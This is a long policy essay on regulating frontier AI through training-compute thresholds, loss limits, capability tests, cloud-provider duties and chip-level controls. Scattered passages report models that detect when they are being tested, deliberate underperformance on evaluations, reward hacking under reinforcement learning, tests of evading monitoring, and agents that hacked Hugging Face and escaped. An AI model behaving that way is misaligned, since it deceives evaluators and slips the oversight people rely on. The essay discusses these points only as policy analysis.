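At a sixfold annual decline, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold in a little over 15 months (log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years). A model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train when SB 53 came into force in January 2026 would therefore take less than 10<sup>25</sup> by the summer of 2027. Its developer could then train an equally capable model without reaching either the Californian or the European threshold.

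The date depends heavily on the rate of progress. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses an older estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for the requirement to fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (halving every 16 months) | 53 months |
| 3.5-fold (the estimate of Whitfill and colleagues) | 22 months |
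| 6-fold | 15 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, lawmakers would have to revise the threshold every few years. The Reason Foundation adds that an outdated threshold also continues to cover inefficient models that are no longer especially capable. California has asked its Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, but the legislature has to adopt any changes.

To keep up with a sixfold fall each year, California would have to lower its threshold to 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in January 2027 and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in January 2028. A developer could reach the 2028 threshold in about three and a half months on 758 H100s, the number that a Chinese company can rent abroad before the American remote-access rule requires a licence. The run would cost around $4 million. A threshold that low would no longer apply only to a handful of giant companies, and a regulator that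 watched only large clusters would miss the training.

DeepSeek's R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took less than half the FLOP set as the EU's threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, but only after someone had recognized its capabilities.

### Anthropic's models and the proposal for a lower line

The strongest evidence of erosion comes from Anthropic's records. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, many with far less. McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out part of the training.

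Anthropic's smaller models are not "frontier models" under California law, and the state's duties on individual models do not apply to them, unless the law counts compute that Anthropic leaves out. If even one of Anthropic's models crossed the compute threshold, the company would be a large frontier developer and would need a risk plan, but it would have no legal duty to publish a safety report on each smaller model. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, so this gap would matter more with a company less willing to do so.

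The disclosure alarmed some people who want international limits on compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that developers with small, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models. Under one proposed agreement, developers could safely share better algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If so, a threshold at that level still identifies the very best models, but misses some that came close to them or led for a while.

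Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. By the calculation above, the change would offset about 15 months of progress at sixfold a year, after which lawmakers would face the same problem again.

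David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes this threshold. In October he warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that at the end of November he argued the costs would fall on smaller developers and give better-funded ones an advantage. He also put the compute of leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, but Anthropic's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison.

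Sacks's concern about cost has more merit. A start-up can raise the $14 million needed for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and more start-ups will do so as they grow. A revenue test would address much of this concern by limiting the heaviest duties to companies that could afford them. The burden on small developers therefore depends more on that test than on whether the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

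### What the count leaves out

Lawmakers could account for better pretraining algorithms by lowering the compute threshold from time to time. In a 2025 essay with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI argues that this will probably not be enough, because the way developers make models has also changed. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training compute. Developers now also rely on several other methods. Caputo made a similar point in January 2025, when he warned that laws on frontier AI are largely based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs are the way to get stronger models.

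A simple sum counts every operation equally, but some operations improve a model far more than others. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 on GPT-4o, and spent less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute on the extra training. That training, together with more time to reason, raised the score from 48% to 77% on a set of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI believes that spending the same compute on further pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. A developer could therefore pretrain a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, spend another 10% on reasoning training, and have a much better model that is still just below California's threshold.

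This distortion may shrink. In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and both state laws count it toward their thresholds. If reasoning training comes to make up most of a run's compute, the total will rise and put more reasoning models above the thresholds.

Other methods use a lot of compute that no official total fully counts. In distillation, the student model's total leaves out the operations used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the student would need only 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> and fall below both thresholds. The ratio may not hold, since DistilBERT was a small model that did narrow tasks.

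Developers also use models to write training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, although Epoch AI calls that an extreme case. The EU includes this compute in its total, but President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has revoked, did not. None of these rules counts the compute used for reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers credited their 2025 gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly to a model of this kind.

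A model's abilities also depend on what its developer connects to it. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files, tools and databases, which makes it far better at programming without any more training. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without them. Training compute does not reflect these gains, because the model is the same with or without the tools.

Epoch AI still considers training-compute thresholds useful because it expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. In its view, a threshold can identify models that deserve scrutiny even if it predicts their abilities badly. Anthropic's 2026 models weaken that case, since a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have missed some frontier models.

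### A limit based on prediction

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed instead measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is e<sup>loss</sup>, if the logarithm is natural, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

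OpenAI measures its models' loss on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis for the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A more recent model, which scored 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

Pachocki's proposal goes further than a compute threshold, because AI companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A legislature could also use loss to decide which models must undergo tests.

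Loss has a major advantage over a count of operations because it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. If a developer trains an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, the compute can fall below the threshold, but the loss stays the same. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity called loss much better than compute for this reason.

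Its great weakness is that it leaves out everything after pretraining. Kaplan replied to OpenAI by comparing several models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures. The last two columns apply two illustrative limits.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Blocked by a loss limit of 0.88? | Blocked by a capability limit of 145? |
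|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

Any loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three Claude models with almost identical loss. thezvi finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would constrain developers more now than it would have in those years.

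Comparing companies is also difficult because each developer measures loss on its own text, and some split text into tokens differently, which changes the score of an otherwise identical model. Pachocki admits this but thinks companies could find comparable measures if they were more open.

Companies under a binding limit would also have reasons to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign almost zero probability to every token containing that letter, and because the logarithm of a number near zero is very negative, its loss on ordinary text would be very high despite its capability. They still favour perplexity limits as one part of a wider agreement to slow down, though they rank other proposals higher.

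Kaplan is also concerned about what developers would do instead. They could rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, its larger models did better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But models have become better at detecting when they are being tested, so some of this improvement may not be real. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, and make a larger jump once the limit was lifted.

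### Tests of ability

Regulators could test what a model can do instead of measuring its compute or loss. Such tests come closest to what concerns regulators, and would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. Kaplan would include general capability scores in any system for pacing AI, along with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

However, a developer can't run tests until a model is at least partly trained, and by then it may already be using the model internally. The results also depend on how many tokens the testers allow, as the UK's AI Security Institute found with hacking tasks. A legal trigger would have to specify the token limit and the tools, and these would need to be revised as models improved. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. According to OpenAI, those in use at the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by GPT-4.

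Deliberate underperformance on evaluations is harder to deal with. If a good result brings legal duties, a developer benefits from not bringing out its model's full abilities. Pachocki also expects future models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them.

Somebody must also decide which models to test, since no agency could examine even the more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen. A compute threshold could be used to make that first selection with little effort, and the duties could then depend on the test results. The threshold could be imprecise, as long as it is low enough to include the models that matter. This would be an argument for 10<sup>25</sup> over 10<sup>26</sup>, because a harmless model above the threshold would only have to go through one set of tests.

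### Rules on companies

A law could also apply to a developer as a whole, whatever the size of each model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already do this in part, because once a company has trained one model above the threshold, the company itself must meet duties such as maintaining a risk plan. Epoch AI notes that regulating organisations avoids most arguments about which operations to count.

A company-wide rule can also cover activities before any release. Kaplan proposes tracking how much AI speeds up a company's research, placing outside auditors inside the company, and having staff wait before using a new model to build its successor. A threshold on one training run does not fit any of these measures. A company that automated its entire research department with several modest models would not trigger it.

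Choosing which companies to cover is difficult. Revenue is easy to verify, but it lags success by a year or more, so a young developer can train a powerful model before it earns much. A $500 million revenue threshold could therefore exempt developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open-weight models reach users worldwide, while covering Alibaba because its affiliates' sales count toward the total. Spending on AI research would better indicate a developer's ambitions, but officials would have to rely on figures that companies can present in different ways.

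California and New York also cannot regulate developers that do not operate there. New York's RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. Either state could find it hard to enforce its law against a foreign developer that only publishes its model's parameters and has no office there.

### Rules on use

All of these triggers depend on the developer or its model, but critics think that the context of use matters more. The same model can help a pupil with algebra or run for hours with access to a company's network, and only the second use can cause serious damage. On the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, a larger token budget improved results as much as about 13 months of progress, close to the 15 months that separate a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> from one of 10<sup>25</sup>. Epoch AI suggests that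 policymakers could put more weight on the applications where the largest risks would arise. The EU's AI Act has such rules for uses like hiring and credit scoring, and they apply regardless of a model's training compute.

Regulating how AI is used works well where an organisation makes a decision that affects someone else. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans is easy to identify and has a regulator, and the harm depends more on how the bank uses the model than on how much compute went into training it. Most harm from AI so far has probably been closer to this kind than to a catastrophe.

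For the risks that led lawmakers to adopt thresholds, rules on use either come too late or apply to nobody. A criminal who asks an open-weight model for help with a cyberattack is already breaking the law and has no reason to fear another rule. OpenAI itself was running the agents that hacked Hugging Face when they escaped, so there was no customer for a rule to govern. Only duties on the developer could have required OpenAI to contain the agents or report the breach.

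## Using cloud providers and chips to enforce rules on use

Enforcing a rule on how people use AI requires someone who can notice a forbidden use and stop it. Companies that rent out computing power are an obvious choice, since many large models run on their machines. Governments already give businesses similar duties. Banks must check who their customers are, airlines verify passengers' identities and turn some away, and laws in several countries require cloud providers to report images of child sexual abuse. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites these precedents in proposing that cloud providers help enforce rules on AI. A provider can easily shut down a customer's work, but it may never learn what the work was for.

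### Four jobs for a cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* gives cloud providers four jobs. The most familiar is security, which means protecting customers' models and data with guards, firewalls and encryption. Large providers do this well enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not government-backed hackers. Security matters for rules on use because anyone who steals a model can run it without its developer's restrictions.

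Cloud providers already keep records of who rented which chips and for how long, so that they can bill customers. After an accident or an attack, investigators could use these records to trace the responsible model to a company.

Verification takes more effort because the provider has to check a customer's claims, such as its identity or that it is not training a model above a legal threshold. Enforcement means refusing, slowing or suspending compute for a customer that breaks the rules. Providers can suspend a whole account at any time, and they often do.

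The EU requires developers to notify officials of very large training runs, and cloud providers could help enforce this rule. A provider could ask for proof of notification before renting out enough chips for such a run. It could then compare the customer's actual usage with the declared usage, ask about any difference, and alert the regulator if the explanation made no sense. The provider could do this without knowing how anyone intended to use the model.

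### What a provider can see

Providers know a lot about how their machines are running and very little about the software on them.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Signs of training or inference |
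| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Stronger signs of training or inference |
| Code, data and model settings | No | What the customer is doing |

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on 16-bit numbers, even at full speed. The provider can therefore tell from the bill alone that the customer did not complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on those machines.

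Telling training from inference takes more data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly steady rate. The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns but communicate little with the internet. A chatbot constantly receives questions and sends back answers, and its workload rises and falls with the number of users. In interviews for *Governing Through the Cloud*, large and small providers said they often collect this kind of data already, because it helps them run their services efficiently.

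In one study, software trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT supercomputer identified which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95% accuracy. A 5% error rate could still produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 break a rule, and its software misjudges 5% of jobs of either kind. It would flag nine or ten of the jobs that break the rule and about 50 that don't, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. Accuracy might also be lower in a commercial data centre, where hardware and software vary more than in a laboratory. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends that providers also ask customers to declare what they are doing, and follow up when the software is unsure.

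Even a perfect classifier would not reveal a customer's purpose. A model that answers customers' complaints and one that writes fraudulent emails can run on the same chips with the same pattern of traffic. For the same reason, a provider that only rents out machines cannot currently block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, though it can block the customer. Companies that sell answers from a model can enforce rules on use more easily because the requests pass through their own software.

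### Terms about use in American chip rules

American chip rules deal with this limit mainly by basing restrictions on who the customer is, though a few terms also depend on what the customer does.

The clearest example is the remote-access rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems. According to WilmerHale, such a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that a system which generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. A Chinese video company could therefore rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to decide which clips its users see, but if it used some of them to generate advertisements, those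 chips would no longer be exempt.

This makes the legality of renting out a chip depend on the customer's product, which is unusual for an export rule. Compliance will be hard to check because the data centre can't normally read its customer's code and will depend heavily on what the customer says. The word "exclusively" helps a little, since a single generative product breaks the condition and would be visible to its users.

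Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train models for companies covered by the rule, or to supply models to them. A start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owners could therefore fall under the rule because of its clients. It is less clear whether the start-up would be supplying a model if it published the model's parameters and a Chinese company downloaded them, and BIS may have to decide this.

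To comply, sellers need to know a lot about companies they have never dealt with. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), they must obtain customer records from each data centre that show whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. This is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs. Since the rule also covers models trained for someone else, a seller may need to know about the clients of a data centre's customers.

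The conditions still apply to the chips after the sale. Even if a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use requires one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The licences for selling H200s to China require the buyer to screen its users and the sale to comply with BIS's existing controls on end uses. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product before export, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

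#### Conditions for approved data centres

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offered data-centre operators easier access to chips in return for accepting conditions. Mondaq (2025) describes two kinds of approval. A "universal" operator, from the United States or certain allied countries, could build data centres almost anywhere with a single authorisation. A "national" operator could build in specified places up to a specified size. Neither could build in countries under a US arms embargo.

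Universal operators had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. An operator with 100,000 chips, for example, could have placed at most 7,000 in Malaysia and would have needed at least four such countries to use its full allowance of 25,000. Both kinds of operator also accepted limits on their activities under the programme and had to report to BIS.

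This was never tested, because BIS had stopped enforcing the rule by the time the security duties for approved operators were due to start, which was 15 January 2026 according to JD Supra (2025). The rule would also have required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The November 2026 rule abolished that control too, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

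Even so, the bargain was sensible, because an operator that wants more chips next year has a good reason to obey the conditions attached to this year's. The United States now makes such bargains country by country, and the terms do not have to concern how the chips are used. In July 2026, when BIS allowed approved companies in the United Arab Emirates to receive advanced chips without a licence, it cited the country's commitment to invest in American data infrastructure.

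#### A proposal for American cloud providers

None of these measures deals with a criminal who rents chips in Virginia. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 came closer. American cloud providers would have had to identify the real owner behind every account, according to Akin (2024), and report any transaction with a foreigner that could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The department could have restricted or banned accounts in a country, or a particular person's accounts, if it had reasonable grounds to suspect attacks launched from American cloud services.

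The proposal rested partly on President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, and partly on President Trump's January 2021 order about cyberattacks. The proposed reports and bans both concerned foreigners. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that the emergency powers behind such rules apply to dealings with foreign persons, so similar duties for American customers would probably need a new law.

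### Two customers who lost their provider

Cloud providers have sometimes cut off customers for misusing a service, usually without a government rule requiring it. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon suspended its hosting of the social network Parler, telling the company that it had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Amazon did not need to inspect private data because the posts were public. Parler went offline and sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler returned with another hosting company about five weeks after going offline.

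Microsoft faced a harder case in August 2025, when The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using the company's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but the company also promises not to look at its customers' data. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had reviewed only its own business records. These records, which included how much storage the Israeli defence ministry used in the Netherlands and which AI services it bought, supported parts of the newspaper's account.

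In September, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services but kept other contracts with Israel, including those for cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

In both cases the provider learned about the use from outside its own systems. Amazon could read public posts, and Microsoft acted after journalists had found sources inside the organisations involved. Microsoft's records helped confirm a suspicion but had not raised one, or at least had not led the company to act. A fraudster who uses a model quietly is less likely to attract attention from the public or journalists.

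Neither cut-off seems to have ended the activity, although two well-publicised cases are not much evidence. Providers also close accounts for fraud or spam without anyone reporting it, and some of those customers may never find another host. A cut-off has the most effect when compute is scarce, because switching providers is then harder. Parler needed ordinary servers, which are easy to find, whereas a company with a large AI product might wait months for the thousands of advanced chips it needs during a shortage like that of 2026.

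### Controls built into chips

Cloud providers can't enforce anything on chips that their users own. Some policymakers would therefore like the hardware to report its location, record its use or stop working when a licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means a working system exists, and "near-term" means engineers could build one without fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" look technically plausible but have no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build "speculative" ones. The table gives the ratings of the mechanisms most relevant to rules on use.

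| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by a cloud provider | Suspend an account or limit its chips | Currently deployable |
| Location check by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant location check in hardware | Do the same with stronger protection | Requires R&D |
| Usage meter on the chip | Count the operations a chip performs | Requires R&D |
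| Proof of workload | Let a developer prove facts about a job without revealing its code | Requires R&D |
| Off-switch with an expiring licence | Slow or stop a chip unless someone renews its licence | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement by a government | Shut down chips in the wrong country | Requires R&D, and speculative politically |
| Joint approval of training runs | Start a large run only if several parties sign | Speculative |

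#### Location, metering and licences

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. If a server in Singapore gets the answer after four milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years.

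Such a check could help BIS find smuggled chips, but it would not identify who was using them. A chip in Malaysia would pass whether a local hospital or a Chinese AI company was renting it. Location checks can therefore supplement customer checks but not replace them.

Usage meters are further off. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power, but engineers designed these to find faults, and a regulator would need much more reliable records. By one estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware controls, and the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If the work started at the end of 2026, regulators could not rely on the meters until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

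An expiring licence gives a chip a fixed allowance of computation, and the chip needs a new code from the licensing authority before the allowance runs out. In one design, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each check the licence and control a piece of essential logic. Ten thousand such circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. In another design, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires, so 758 H100s would do the work of about eight. A commercial version of the idea already exists in Intel processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

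These mechanisms would mostly enforce rules about place and quantity. A government could refuse to renew the licence of a company that misused its model, but the chips would then stop all other work too, including work for customers who had done nothing wrong.

Proof of workload comes closest to enforcing rules on how developers use compute. Some chips can already run a program in a protected area and issue a signed record of it. A developer might one day use such a record to prove, without revealing the model, that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, or that it left a banned dataset out of training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the versions then available on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, which ruled out large training runs. The records would also show what a developer did with the chips but little about the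 intentions of somebody who later uses the model.

#### The Chip Security Act

The best-known attempt to put one of these mechanisms into American law is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. House members introduced a companion bill the same month. The act has not become law. As introduced, it would require that, within 180 days of enactment, export-controlled AI chips have a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had reached the wrong place or user, and officials would study whether to require further mechanisms.

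The bill starts with location checks, the most mature option in the table, since software could do them on existing chips. A 180-day deadline would be very tight for anything that required a new chip design.

Resistance to location checks on chips comes mainly from mistrust of what else they might do. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor. The following week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. A location check does not need a kill switch, but foreign buyers may doubt that Washington would require only location checks. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install. Optional software would reassure honest operators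 but would probably give BIS little information about the chips it most wants to find.

### The case against making providers enforce rules

Customers object most readily on grounds of confidentiality, because they keep their models and trade secrets on providers' machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can estimate the scale and type of a job from billing and technical data they already hold, and that only a few large companies would come under scrutiny. Privacy law also protects individuals more strictly than companies. This is a good reply for rules about how much compute a customer uses, but a rule about what the compute is used for would eventually require someone to look at requests or data, which Microsoft declined to do in the case of Unit 8200.

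Foreign customers also worry that the provider's own government will read the records. American authorities used surveillance law to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. European judges have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Providers could instead report to the customer's own government, at least among allies. That would calm some fears in Europe but do little for relations between the United States and China.

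Enforcement also gives power to a few firms. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and several of them build their own models or invest in companies that do. A provider with a legal duty to stop dangerous customers could use it as a pretext to cut off a competitor. Compliance costs would also weigh more heavily on small providers, which could leave the largest with an even bigger share. However, providers can already cut off customers. Amazon dropped Parler under its own terms of service, and Parler had no regulator to appeal to. A law that said when a provider may cut off a customer, and gave the customer a right of appeal, could limit the provider's discretion.

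A law of that kind would still not help where the provider and the developer are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so no independent intermediary can keep records or refuse service. For such cases, *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests whistleblower protections and direct inspections by a regulator.

#### Mistaken cut-offs

Mistakes are likely because the penalties are lopsided. In February 2026 the American company Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS $252 million for illegal exports of chipmaking equipment, which was twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allowed. Suppose a seller earns a profit margin m on a sale worth V, and there is a chance p that the buyer is barred. If BIS caught every violation and always imposed the maximum penalty, the seller would expect to gain mV and lose 2pV, so it would refuse the customer whenever

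p > m / 2

With a margin of 20%, the seller would turn away anyone with more than a 10% chance of being barred, even though up to nine in ten such customers might be legitimate. In practice, BIS misses some violations and often settles for less, which makes sellers more willing to take risks. But sellers aren't fined for refusing innocent customers, and under the November rule a data centre's failure to answer questions counts as a warning sign. Start-ups with complicated foreign ownership are likely to suffer most.

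Wrongly suspending an existing customer can do more harm than refusing a new one, because other people may depend on the suspended customer's product. A provider that can't tell one model from another has to suspend everything in the account. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes milder steps, such as limiting the chips available to a suspicious job while the provider asks questions, as banks do when they hold a payment for review. It also recommends an appeals process and a clear division of roles between providers and the government. These measures would reduce the damage from errors but would give real offenders more time.

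#### Customers who move elsewhere

The remaining objection is that a customer can move to a provider with looser rules, as Parler and Unit 8200 both illustrate. If only one country made its providers police AI, some customers would move abroad, and the country would lose both their business and information about them. Those customers might well include the ones that officials most wanted to watch.

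Defenders reply that governments can make access to chips depend on joining the scheme. Banks around the world follow common anti-money-laundering standards partly because they need access to the American financial system, and *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests similar terms for advanced chips. The November 2026 rule already works somewhat like this. It covers American chips in data centres in any foreign country, and Greenberg Traurig notes that governments which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

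That threat works only while buyers can't get good chips elsewhere. Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's, so few companies outside China could switch to it soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this advantage may end before the hardware is ready. Chips with reliable meters and licences would become common only in the 2030s, and if other countries were making comparable chips by then, buyers who disliked the conditions could choose chips without them.

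## Whether compute controls make AI safer

Compute controls could make AI safer by making models less able to do harm or by giving developers more time to make them behave well. Controls can limit what models are able to do even if nobody at the AI company cares about safety, but whether extra time makes AI safer depends on how developers use it.

### Ability and willingness

Compute controls affect what a model is able to do. A model that can't find flaws in web browsers is no threat to browsers, even if it is willing to look for them, but a model that can find them is safe only if it refuses to help attackers or something else stops them. Refusals, honesty and resistance to manipulation come mostly, as Kaplan noted, from the training that follows pretraining, in which developers choose the examples and the rewards.

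To train a model to refuse requests for malware, a developer needs examples of such requests, examples of good replies and a way to grade new answers. The developer must also accept that the model will sometimes refuse legitimate programming requests. None of this takes many chips. A developer with a tenth of a rival's compute can therefore train a model that refuses malware requests more often than the rival's does, and having more compute doesn't ensure that a developer does this training.

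Some safety measures need compute. Filters that screen users' requests run on chips, and testers need large token budgets to find out what a model can do, as the AI Security Institute's hacking tests showed. Larger models may also behave slightly better, as Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour weakly suggested, so a cut in compute could make models behave slightly worse.

Distillation adds to this risk, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers to save compute can leave out the refusals.

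### Dearer compute and rival developers

Developers in a race may neglect safety because they fear coming second. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how the price of compute affects that choice. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (X<sub>p</sub>) and safety (X<sub>s</sub>):

p = B × X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

s = A × X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> / p<sup>θ</sup>

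The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance p and safety s grow with compute, and A and B are constants. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. A developer avoids causing a disaster with probability s / (1 + s), so s = 9 means a 90% chance. Better performance improves a developer's odds of winning a fixed prize. If a disaster happens, every developer loses the prize and suffers some further damage.

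Jensen and colleagues find that if the rivals are identical, raising the price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if θβ is greater than α. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, the extra safety compute multiplies s by 2<sup>α</sup>, but the higher performance divides it by 2<sup>θβ</sup>. When θβ is greater than α, the second effect is larger, so more compute makes the system more dangerous, and a higher price helps by discouraging developers from buying it.

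The paper's abstract summarises this condition as performance scaling faster than safety, which is only loosely right. If α and β are equal, performance and safety respond equally to compute, but whether compute controls make AI safer still depends on θ. The introduction states the condition backwards.

The table applies the equations to two identical developers with α = β = 0.5. In a disaster, each loses the prize and a further half of its value. At the original price, each has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, so there is a 19% chance that at least one of them causes a disaster. The price of compute then doubles, and both developers choose their best response.

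| θ | Change in performance compute | Change in safety compute | Chance of disaster after the price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −53% | −46% | 21% |
| 1 | −50% | −50% | 19% |
| 2 | −36% | −53% | 18% |

Developers cut their safety compute by about half in every row, but when θ is 2, disaster still becomes less likely because the weaker systems are easier to make safe. Doubling the price of compute is a drastic policy, yet here it changes the risk by only one or two percentage points in either direction.

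Nobody knows the value of θ for modern AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew. This is weak evidence that cheaper compute might help. But the study measured how chatbots answer people, and the tradeoff could be much steeper for an AI agent that can break into computer networks.

#### When the price rises for only one side

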